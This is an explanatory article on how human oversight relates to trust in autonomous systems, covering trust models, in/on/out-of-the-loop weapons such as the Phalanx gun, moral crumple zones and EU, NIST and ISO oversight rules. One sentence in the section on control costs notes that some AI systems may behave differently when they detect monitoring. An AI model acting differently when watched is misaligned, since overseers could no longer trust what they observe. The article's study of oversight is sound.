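# Human oversight as a part of trust in autonomous systems

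## What trust and human oversight mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Human oversight of such a system is a person's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop it, together with the arrangements that make this possible. People who build or use autonomous systems often offer human oversight as a reason to trust these systems. The strength of that reason depends on what the overseer can actually do and on what "trust" means.

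A listed bank might use an AI system to draft a notice to shareholders about its half-year profit and dividend. An employee then reads the draft, checks the figures against the accounts, rewrites a sentence and releases the notice. This example is simplified, but the practice is a current issue for banks. In *Understanding requisite trust factors for shareholders of ASX listed banks*, Batch (2022) interviewed thirty people about AI-written communication from listed Australian banks, and "human intervention" was one of the themes in their answers.

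### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what another party or a system does. A shareholder who reads the notice trusts it if she is willing to leave her savings in the bank because of it, knowing that it could be wrong. Reliance means acting on a system's output, so she also relies on the notice if she then keeps her shares because of the dividend figure. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make it reasonable to trust a party or system, whether or not anyone does. Here those qualities include how often the bank's software gets a figure right and how well the member of staff knows the accounts.

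Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. A shareholder who thinks the bank careless may still rely on the notice because she has to vote on Friday and has no other source. People can also be suspicious of a careful bank or mistake a careless one for a sound one. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore separate actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, and both from the attitude of trust and from trusting behaviour. They cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their own judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. A researcher would have concluded from the questionnaire alone that people hold back from AI advice, and would have missed the difference in stated trust by looking only at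 behaviour.

The idea of trust as a willingness comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the second to do something that matters to it, and is willing to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Everett and colleagues quote two versions of this definition, and both omit the last phrase. The phrase matters here because human oversight is an ability to monitor and control, so the best-known definition of trust disregards the oversight that is supposed to support it.

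Mayer and colleagues also distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it. The trustor (the one who trusts) is exposed to risk only when she acts on her willingness, and in their model she does so when her trust is greater than the risk she perceives. They also distinguished trust from predictability. In their example, a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, so employees can predict him perfectly and keep bad news to themselves. A drafting system that overstated profit by the same margin every time would be predictable in the same way.

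In the 1995 model, whether a party is worth trusting depends on its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets the trustee (the one trusted) get results in a particular domain. It does not carry over to other domains, so someone good at accounts may be poor at explaining them. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is her perception that the trustee keeps to principles she finds acceptable. Each can vary independently of the others. The bank might employ excellent accountants and still word its notices mainly to hold up the share price, in which case a shareholder who noticed would doubt its benevolence but not its ability. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

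In the 1995 model, all three grounds are perceptions, so it describes how trustworthy a party seems. Here, trustworthiness means how trustworthy the party actually is. A reassuring line at the foot of the notice could make the party seem more trustworthy without making it any more trustworthy.

These ideas about trust may not apply to machines at all. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that the trustor sees as acting with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Everett and colleagues report that some philosophers draw the same line for AI, arguing that one can rely on a program as one relies on a chair, but that real trust needs a partner capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should.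 Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". The philosophers could still be right, since a common habit can be a mistake, but the habit is worth studying. The objection is also weaker where a human overseer is present, because part of what the shareholder is asked to trust is a person.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), made the most useful translation from people to machines. For them trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and the three human grounds have mechanical counterparts:

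- Performance corresponds to ability. It concerns what the automation does and how reliably.
- Process corresponds to integrity. It concerns how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose corresponds to benevolence. It concerns why the designers built the automation, and whether people are using it for that.

The employee who checks the bank's draft is also a trustor. She has to use these kinds of evidence to decide how much to trust the software, and the shareholder's trust depends partly on how well she decides.

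### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in a given situation. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line on a graph of the user's trust against the automation's capability. The area above the line is over-trust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and the area below it is under-trust, which they called distrust. Over-trust tends to produce misuse, meaning that people rely on the automation when they should not. Under-trust tends to produce disuse, meaning that they reject help that would have benefited them.

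Their examples of misuse come from transport. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In both cases, people with the authority to take over were present. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

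The words "in the situation at hand" matter in the definition because a system can be more reliable at one task than at another. Suppose that the bank's software copies figures correctly 99 times in 100 but describes legal risks correctly only 80 times in 100. A checker who treats every paragraph as 90 per cent reliable is about right on average but wrong about both parts. She spends too long on the figures and too little on the legal wording. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means that trust varies with the particular function. Temporal specificity means that trust changes over time as the system's capability rises and falls with conditions. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the system can do barely changes the user's trust.

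Calibrated trust does not guarantee sensible reliance. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they do not trust, as with the shareholder who must vote on Friday. How often people follow a machine's advice is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it.

### In, on and out of the loop

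Engineers and soldiers commonly describe oversight by where the human stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. The positions are easiest to tell apart by what the person must do before the system acts.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene in time.

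One machine can occupy all three positions. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess whether it has destroyed it, all without human help. In manual mode, the gun identifies threats and recommends firing, but the human is in the loop because an operator has to fire it.

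In automatic mode, the Phalanx's computer picks out the threat and opens fire unless somebody stops it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the gun allows manual override. In *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, Nahavandi (2017) mentions an abort button that lets a supervisor reject the system's decision, and he classes the Phalanx as a human-on-the-loop weapon on that basis.

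Whether a supervisor is out of the loop depends on how fast she can react and how much time she has, as much as on the gun's mode. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. If the gun is in automatic mode and she needs twelve seconds to notice the track on her screen, judge whether it is hostile and reach the button, she is out of the loop, even though the button works and she is sitting next to it.

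Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential case for banning fully autonomous weapons, defined them to include both weapons with a human out of the loop and weapons with a human nominally on the loop whose supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. In a briefing paper on the Pentagon's 2012 policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the American term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with and without human supervision, so the label alone does not show whether anyone can stop the weapon.

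Small changes to the bank's software would move the staff member who approves its notice between the same positions. As described, she is in the loop, because the notice waits for her approval. If the software sent each notice at nine o'clock unless she cancelled it, she would be on the loop. If it published the notice as soon as the accounts closed, she would be out of the loop and could only issue a correction.

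Graded schemes of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Their levels of automation run from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves (human in the loop). At level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before acting (human on the loop). At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

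The ladder of automation levels has lasted longer than its makers intended. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people took the levels. Shneiderman objects that a single ladder makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He proposes separate scales for automation and human control, so that a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control than before.

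This seems right about tools that a person steers throughout. It helps less with a machine that must act in seconds, as Shneiderman accepts. He groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers as devices that leave no time for human intervention. Nahavandi describes the Phalanx gun as having a human supervisor who can veto its actions. Both descriptions can be true of the same gun at different times, which is a reason to check whether a person is "on the loop" in each situation rather than treat it as a fixed property of the design.

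### Weapons and public relations

The gun and the bank's notice each belong to a larger field.

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its operator may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The working definition in *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on these weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), includes such weapons even when a human has set the parameters of their targets.

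Public relations research is the academic study of how organisations communicate and build relationships with the groups they affect. Researchers study trust because, as Batch explains, if an organisation cannot establish trust, its audience will receive its messages differently, and it may lose shareholders' investment.

Several questions follow from these definitions. Does the power to intervene add to trust in a system or replace that trust? Where do official frameworks, laws and trust questionnaires place human oversight? What does an overseer need in order to catch an error, and how does coming to trust the system affect how closely she watches it? How do states define human control over weapons, and what has military experience shown about it? If a bank prints an assurance message, a statement that a human oversees the system, do readers trust the system more? Is it true that public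 relations research, which has its own models of trust, left out human oversight?

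## How the power to intervene bears on trust

The bank in the earlier example tells its shareholders that they can trust the notice because a member of staff can check and stop it. But Mayer and colleagues' definition suggests that people need trust when they lack control. If so, the power to intervene should make trust unnecessary, which makes it an odd reason to give for trust.

Different professions have also taken up trust and control separately. McFarland observes in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* that AI developers usually speak of trust, and try to make the system trustworthy and the operator's trust calibrated. Lawyers and diplomats usually speak of control, and ask whether humans can reliably guide the system's behaviour. McFarland finds that international discussions about regulating autonomous weapons almost never mention relying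 on trust.

He borrows two views of trust and control from research on how organisations govern people. They may be substitutes, so that more of one allows for less of the other, or complements that strengthen each other. Trust can also be placed in the machine, its overseer and the organisation that employs them both, taken together, rather than in the machine alone.

### Control as a substitute for trust

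Suppose the bank's employee recalculates every figure from the ledger before she releases a notice. A shareholder who knows this does not need to trust the software's arithmetic. If the bank drops the recalculation, the shareholder must either trust the software more or stop relying on the notice.

This is a fair description of the shareholder's dealings with the software, but it leaves out the employee. In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) accept that control and trust exclude each other in a narrow sense. They use "strict trust" to mean trust in the other party's own willingness and competence, and anyone who installs a check relies less on it. But control also requires new trust in the check, the person who carries it out, or an authority that would step in. The shareholder now depends on the employee's arithmetic instead of the software's. That is a good exchange if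 the employee's competence is easier to judge, as it probably is for bookkeeping.

Substitution works worst with the machines that people find hardest to trust. Roff and Danks (2018) discuss whether soldiers could trust an autonomous weapon in *Trust but Verify*, and their slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust. Thin trust rests on knowing what the trustee will do and holds only in familiar contexts, while thick trust rests on knowing why the trustee acts, so it can extend to new ones. A soldier needs only thin trust in a truck but thick trust in fellow soldiers, because a battlefield changes quickly and training cannot cover every situation.

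Roff and Danks consider weapons that adapt to changes in context and make their own plans. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar setting, which undermines thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers are unlikely to know its reasons in the way thick trust requires. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

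A commander cannot simply make up for a lack of trust in a weapon by supervising it more closely. A supervisor has to anticipate what the machine will do and recognise when it is wrong, so a machine that is hard to predict is hard to supervise for the same reason that it is hard to trust. The difficulty of supervision also depends on the type of output. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the U.S. Army War College's press, notes that operators can in principle verify a program that identifies enemy vehicles, and retrain it if it is faulty. It treats generative AI for intelligence analysis and military planning as a different challenge. An identification of an enemy tank is either right or wrong, but there is no correct answer to check a campaign plan against.

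### Control as a support for trust

People need less trust to accept a risk when someone can reverse the outcome. In Mayer and colleagues' model, reducing the risk a person perceives can change her behavior as much as raising her trust would. Castelfranchi and Falcone reach a similar result by distinguishing strict trust from "global" trust, the overall trust one needs to rely on another's action. Someone's competence and goodwill may not be enough for others to rely on her, but a safeguard can supply the rest.

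How much the power to intervene supports trust depends partly on how often the overseer catches errors. Let *p* be the chance that a notice contains a serious error, *L* the loss if the error goes out, and *c* the chance that the overseer catches the error in time to stop it. The expected loss is *pL* without an overseer and *p*(1 − *c*)*L* with one. Suppose the software gets the dividend wrong in 2 notices out of 100, and each wrong notice costs the bank $1 million. Without an overseer, the expected loss is $20,000 per notice. An employee who catches 90% of the errors reduces it to $2,000, while one who catches 10% reduces it only to $18,000. In either case, the bank could truthfully say that a person reviews its notices.

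Overseers also introduce errors into correct work. If *f* is the chance that the employee turns a correct notice into a wrong one, the expected loss grows by (1 − *p*)*fL*. If the employee does this to one correct notice in 200, that adds $4,900. The expected loss with the careful employee is then $6,900, so that employee is still well worth having. With the careless employee, the expected loss is $22,900, which is more than the bank would lose with no review.

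Someone else may also gain the power to stop a machine. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks warns that an adversary will try very hard to press a weapon's off button. He would rather have a human make a go/no-go decision before the mission, while she can still examine the system and its context, and accept that everyone may be unable to recall it afterwards. This limits the commander's exposure to circumstances she has examined, which is very useful for a short mission against a known target but less so for a loitering weapon, which can stay in the air long enough for those circumstances to change.

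Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two functions of control. "Pushing or influencing" control aims to prevent mistakes and violations, while "safety, correction, or adjustment" control aims to prevent damage after they happen. An accountant who knows that an auditor will read her work may do it more carefully, which benefits her employer even if the auditor never finds anything. Control can therefore also increase strict trust, because it makes the other party more willing or more effective. Ordinary software performs the same whether or not a human will review its output, so nearly all of the benefit of overseeing it has to come from correction, and depends on how often the overseer actually catches errors.

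McFarland suggests giving control and trust separate roles. Legal control would set limits on what a system may do and interfere as little as possible with how it stays within them. Designers would then ensure that operators never need to trust the system beyond those limits. The bank could apply this proposal by blocking any notice whose figures differ from the ledger, while leaving the wording to the software.

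The proposal suits limits that someone can measure, such as an area, a length of time or a sum of money. It is harder to apply where the limit depends on a judgement. Nobody can enforce a rule against attacking civilians without deciding who is a civilian, and that may be what the operator has to trust the machine to do. McFarland recognises part of this difficulty. He says lawmakers would have to specify limits in terms compatible with human-machine trust, and that this would affect how states review weapons and assign accountability.

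### Trust in the whole arrangement

The shareholder has never seen the bank's software or met the employee who checks it. If she trusts anything, it is probably the bank. That includes the software and the employee, but also the managers who decide how long the employee may spend on each notice and what happens when the employee objects to one.

This resolves much of the original puzzle. The shareholder controls nothing, so she is vulnerable in the sense that Mayer and colleagues' definition requires. Other people have that control, and it is part of what makes the bank trustworthy. Trust and control seem to conflict mainly when one person is supposed to have both, like the employee who decides which paragraphs to check and which to let through.

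According to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), armed forces that develop robots and AI need the trust of their own personnel, the public, and allies. Personnel might operate the controls, while the public and allied governments have to judge the whole organisation from outside.

Roff and Danks's remedies for the lack of trust in autonomous weapons concern people and institutions more than machinery. One is a specialist handler, like the soldiers who work with animals. Another is to train the weapon with its full unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. They also suggest a new process for developing and buying such weapons, so that everyone involved understands what the weapons are and how to use them. They think armies may need all of these. The handler is the most interesting here because the rest of the unit could place thick trust in a fellow soldier who knows the weapon well,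 even if they never understand it themselves.

Shneiderman bases trust in technology on independent oversight by groups such as regulators, bodies that set standards, accounting firms that audit companies, and insurers that compensate people after a failure. Insurance makes the user less vulnerable even though nobody stops the machine. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, offers some evidence that American service members' trust in working with AI depends on regulatory oversight as well as the machines' technical specifications and perceived effectiveness.

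A system with excellent parts may still fail if those parts do not work together. The Boeing 737 MAX had trained pilots, a well-known manufacturer and a government regulator. According to Shneiderman, the designers of MCAS, its automatic flight-control system, believed that MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Passengers who trusted the aircraft because it had pilots were relying on a power to intervene that the pilots did not know how to use.

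Such gaps may become harder to see as people and machines share more of the work. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from January 2025, describes military AI as introducing "distributed agency", in which people and machines share the ability to make choices and act. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell who would catch a given error. The whole-arrangement view best describes what outsiders trust, but to learn whether that trust is justified, someone still has to examine the arrangement from the inside and estimate how often the overseer catches mistakes.

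### What an overseer is supposed to add

Catching mistakes is the most familiar purpose of oversight. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, attribute wrong decisions by AI systems mostly to biased data, the limits of algorithms and unforeseen situations. They add that a human's correction must take effect. If a physician disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion, the program must let her change it, and the changed result must replace the original.

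People also want human judgement in some decisions because they think it wrong in itself for a machine to make them. Killing is the usual example. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue on ethical and legal grounds for keeping all weapon systems under "meaningful human control", though exactly what this requires is still disputed. Someone who objects to machines deciding whom to kill will not change her mind if she hears that the machine makes fewer errors than soldiers. For her, trust in the machine's performance cannot substitute for control. She should be just as dissatisfied with an officer who approves every strike without thinking, even if every strike turns out to be lawful.

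Oversight is also meant to ensure that someone answers for the outcome. Liu and Xu argue that if people can show that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage, there is a clear framework for settling who is accountable. If people give up control completely, responsibility becomes ambiguous, which undermines public trust.

The philosophical basis that Liu and Xu describe is "guidance control", a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later applied it to autonomous systems. The theory ties moral responsibility to two conditions. The person must act through a mechanism, such as deliberation, that recognises and responds to reasons for and against the action, and that mechanism must be her own. An employee who can read the accounts and withhold the notice could meet both conditions. If she sees only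 a green tick and a "release" button, she has almost no reasons to respond to.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can hold an overseer responsible for a system without giving her control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may instead protect the technology's reputation, by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure.

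Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the core's uranium melted.

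Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse. But engineers had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident. The engineers and managers had at least as much control over what happened as the operators did, but they received less of the blame.

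Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, then started again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Elish points out that American certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This leaves only the pilot to blame when the handover goes wrong.

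She finds the same pattern in a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's ordinary automatic braking was off while it drove itself. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down and may have been watching a video. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

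Elish does not think every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which they could see that something was wrong. She limits her argument to how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also credits automation with making air travel much safer.

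In the Increment interview, Danks says that in modern Western armies the person who deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if it fails, so armies have a strong reason not to use weapons they do not trust. The prospect of blame can therefore help prevent an accident, while someone can still refuse to launch. This depends on the person who takes the blame also being the one who chooses. A commander may be in that position, but the Uber driver did not write the software or decide to turn off the braking.

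A defender of oversight could also reply that the operators in Elish's cases never had the control that responsibility requires. At Three Mile Island they did respond to reasons, but those reasons rested on false instrument readings. The remedy would be to give operators better instruments and more authority, and to put more of the blame on whoever failed to provide them. This reply seems right, and it preserves the principle that control and responsibility belong together. But it does not help the shareholder much, because someone outside the bank cannot tell whether an employee can really stop a notice or is mainly there to sign it.

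### The cost of controlling people

Oversight costs money because the bank has to pay the employee to review notices, and the more she reviews, the less the bank saves by using the software. The bank must also decide how closely to manage her, and that decision may have a less visible drawback.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a laboratory game for two players, a "principal" and an "agent". The agent started with 120 points and decided how many to give up. The principal received two points for each one the agent gave up, so the gift stood in for effort at work. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave him free or force him to give a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

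| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when free | Average gift when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 25 | about 12 |
| 10 points | about 23 | about 17.5 |
| 20 points | about 17 | about 25 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by requiring a minimum. Had they all been purely selfish, control would always have helped the principal, because they would have given exactly the minimum when they would otherwise have given nothing. A low minimum prevented very little shirking and put off agents who would have given more, so it left the principal worse off. The highest minimum forced enough out of the selfish agents to make up for this. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

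Because that explanation depends on people feeling distrusted, the result could apply to a human overseer but not to the software she oversees. The employee can resent having to spend at least three minutes on each notice and then spend exactly three. The software has no goodwill to withdraw when the bank restricts what it may publish. Some AI systems may behave differently when they detect that someone is monitoring them, but a game played by people is not evidence about that.

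The effect on people is also less certain than it seems from the original numbers. Later laboratory games reproduced it, but it disappeared when the same minimum bound both players. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign that control backfires in real labour markets. Workers there did return favours, but they worked hardest when their rewards depended on what they did. Research on organisations has since turned to how control and trust affect each other over time, the subject of a set of studies that Lumineau, Long and colleagues introduce in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*.

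For the bank, the high minimum is the least realistic part of Kosfeld and Falk's game. It worked because the principal wanted points and could enforce them. A bank can require an employee to spend three minutes on the page or tick every box, but it can't directly enforce the attention it wants.

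## Where frameworks, laws and trust scales place oversight

An organisation that calls its AI trustworthy may or may not be claiming that a person oversees it. European officials count human oversight as part of trustworthiness, while American officials leave it off their list of trustworthy characteristics and treat it as something for each organisation to arrange. They differ mostly because they are describing different things. A bank employee who checks the program's notices contributes to trustworthiness if the term covers how the bank uses the program, but not if it covers only qualities of the program itself, such as accuracy.

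### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy, and the first is "human agency and oversight". The other six are technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Because a system should meet all seven, an accurate, private and fair system that nobody could oversee would not count as trustworthy. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guidelines after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft.

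The group accepted three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and "human in command". A human in command oversees a system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it. For example, a bank's board is in command if it decides that software may draft dividend notices but not profit warnings. Because the guidelines allow any of the three approaches, a shareholder who knows that the bank follows them still doesn't know whether anyone read her notice before it was sent.

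Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development*, connect the requirement for human oversight to respect for human autonomy, one of the four ethical principles behind the guidelines. The others are prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (openness about how an AI system reaches its decisions). If autonomy is the reason for oversight, people should keep some say over a machine's decisions even when the machine decides well.

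The guidelines had no legal force. In July 2020 the group turned them into a checklist that developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) could fill in for themselves.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank's credit-scoring tool counts as high-risk, but software that drafts shareholder notices probably doesn't. The Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military use, so it doesn't apply to the Phalanx gun.

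Urquhart and colleagues studied the 2021 draft of the Act and concluded that its idea of trustworthiness was fundamentally about managing risk. The final wording of Article 14 supports their reading, because it requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore closer to a final safeguard in the Act than it was in the guidelines.

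The European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 gives the aim just described, and covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider, which is usually the company that develops the system, can build safeguards into it, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company that sells credit-scoring software might program it to hold every refusal until a loan officer has looked at it. It might instead give banks written instructions to review refusals, which is cheaper but depends much more on the bank.

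Paragraph 4 describes the overseer. "As appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable her to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools and methods are available
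- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Suppose the credit-scoring tool is unreliable for self-employed applicants. A loan officer needs to know this, and to see on the screen that a score of 540 reflects a missing tax return rather than unpaid debts. She must be able to approve the loan anyway. If the tool starts rejecting every applicant, she needs a way to switch it off.

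Only the item on automation bias treats the overseer as a possible source of error. The provider must enable her to stay aware of the bias, but does not have to ensure that she resists it. The evidence on whether real overseers can do everything on this list comes more from psychology than from law.

Providing a "safe state" also requires more design work than adding a stop button. Applications can wait in a queue if someone halts a credit-scoring tool, but a car on a motorway still has to go somewhere if someone halts its driving software, so its designers must decide in advance how and where it will stop.

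A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 for most high-risk systems, because the article does not require those systems to wait for approval before acting. If a system acted too fast for anyone to intervene, it would be hard to argue that people could oversee it effectively, though the article sets no minimum time for intervention.

Paragraph 5 is stricter and puts humans in the loop for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

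How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each checker misses 10% of wrong matches and their failures are independent, both will miss a wrong match only 1% of the time. If they are fooled by the same similar-looking faces, the figure could be close to 10%, and the second check would add almost nothing. The requirement to verify separately should help, but two people who look at the same blurred photograph will still share some errors. Both checkers may also work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

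The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore drop the Act's strictest oversight rule in some of the settings where it would matter most, since a wrong match there can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit-scoring tools, from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Omnibus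 did not change the wording of Article 14.

### American and international standards

The closest American equivalent to the European guidelines is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for voluntary use. In that version, a trustworthy AI system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
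- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Human oversight is not on NIST's list of trustworthiness characteristics, but NIST mentions human intervention when it explains some of them. Under safety, for example, it discusses the ability to shut down or modify a system that behaves unexpectedly.

NIST deals with oversight mainly in its advice on what organisations should do. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) summarises this advice as four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Under "govern", an organisation sets out who is responsible for overseeing its AI. Under "map", it defines, assesses and documents how they will do it. An organisation that followed all of this advice would have human oversight, but a software company could claim all seven of NIST's characteristics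 of trustworthy AI for a product without saying who will supervise it.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) also separate human oversight from the properties of a system. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, they write that regulators, standards bodies and academics have converged on a vocabulary of reliability, safety, transparency, accountability, fairness, robustness and privacy. Oversight is missing from this list too, even though they cite the AI Act as one of its sources. In their own model, they place human oversight among the properties of an organisation.

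The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "controllability" for the part of oversight that belongs to the machine. Its 2022 AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in an AI system's functioning, and discusses it under trustworthiness, alongside robustness and transparency. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification devoted to controllability, covers how to observe a system's state, how control passes between the system and whoever takes over, what resources that transfer uses, and how to test controllability.

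Controllability is necessary for human oversight but does not guarantee it. The Phalanx gun is controllable because it has an abort button, even when its supervisor has too little time to press the button. The "external agent" in ISO's definition could also be another program. ISO's better-known standard on AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so it deals with the people who manage the system.

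### The gap in technical research

Computer scientists were slower to study oversight than some other parts of trustworthiness. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the technical literature under six headings: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. It cited the European guidelines but left human agency and oversight, along with some other topics, to a closing section on future directions. That section described these topics as just as important but said they had little literature, "especially for computational methods".

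That explanation is plausible. An engineer can measure robustness by altering thousands of pictures of road signs and counting how many the software misreads, but to measure oversight she has to recruit people, train them, and watch what they do when the software goes wrong. Such experiments existed well before 2021, but psychologists and human factors researchers had done most of them.

Liu and colleagues included control in their definition of trustworthy AI. They wrote that, from the user's point of view, people should always have the right to grant an AI system decision-making power and to withdraw it. But the survey's six main topics did not include a method for ensuring that people can do so.

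### What trust questionnaires ask

Questionnaires about trust measure people's attitudes to a system rather than its trustworthiness. A 2021 review found 30 separate scales, as well as many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies. The most widely used scale is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000 after grouping words that people associate with trust in machines.

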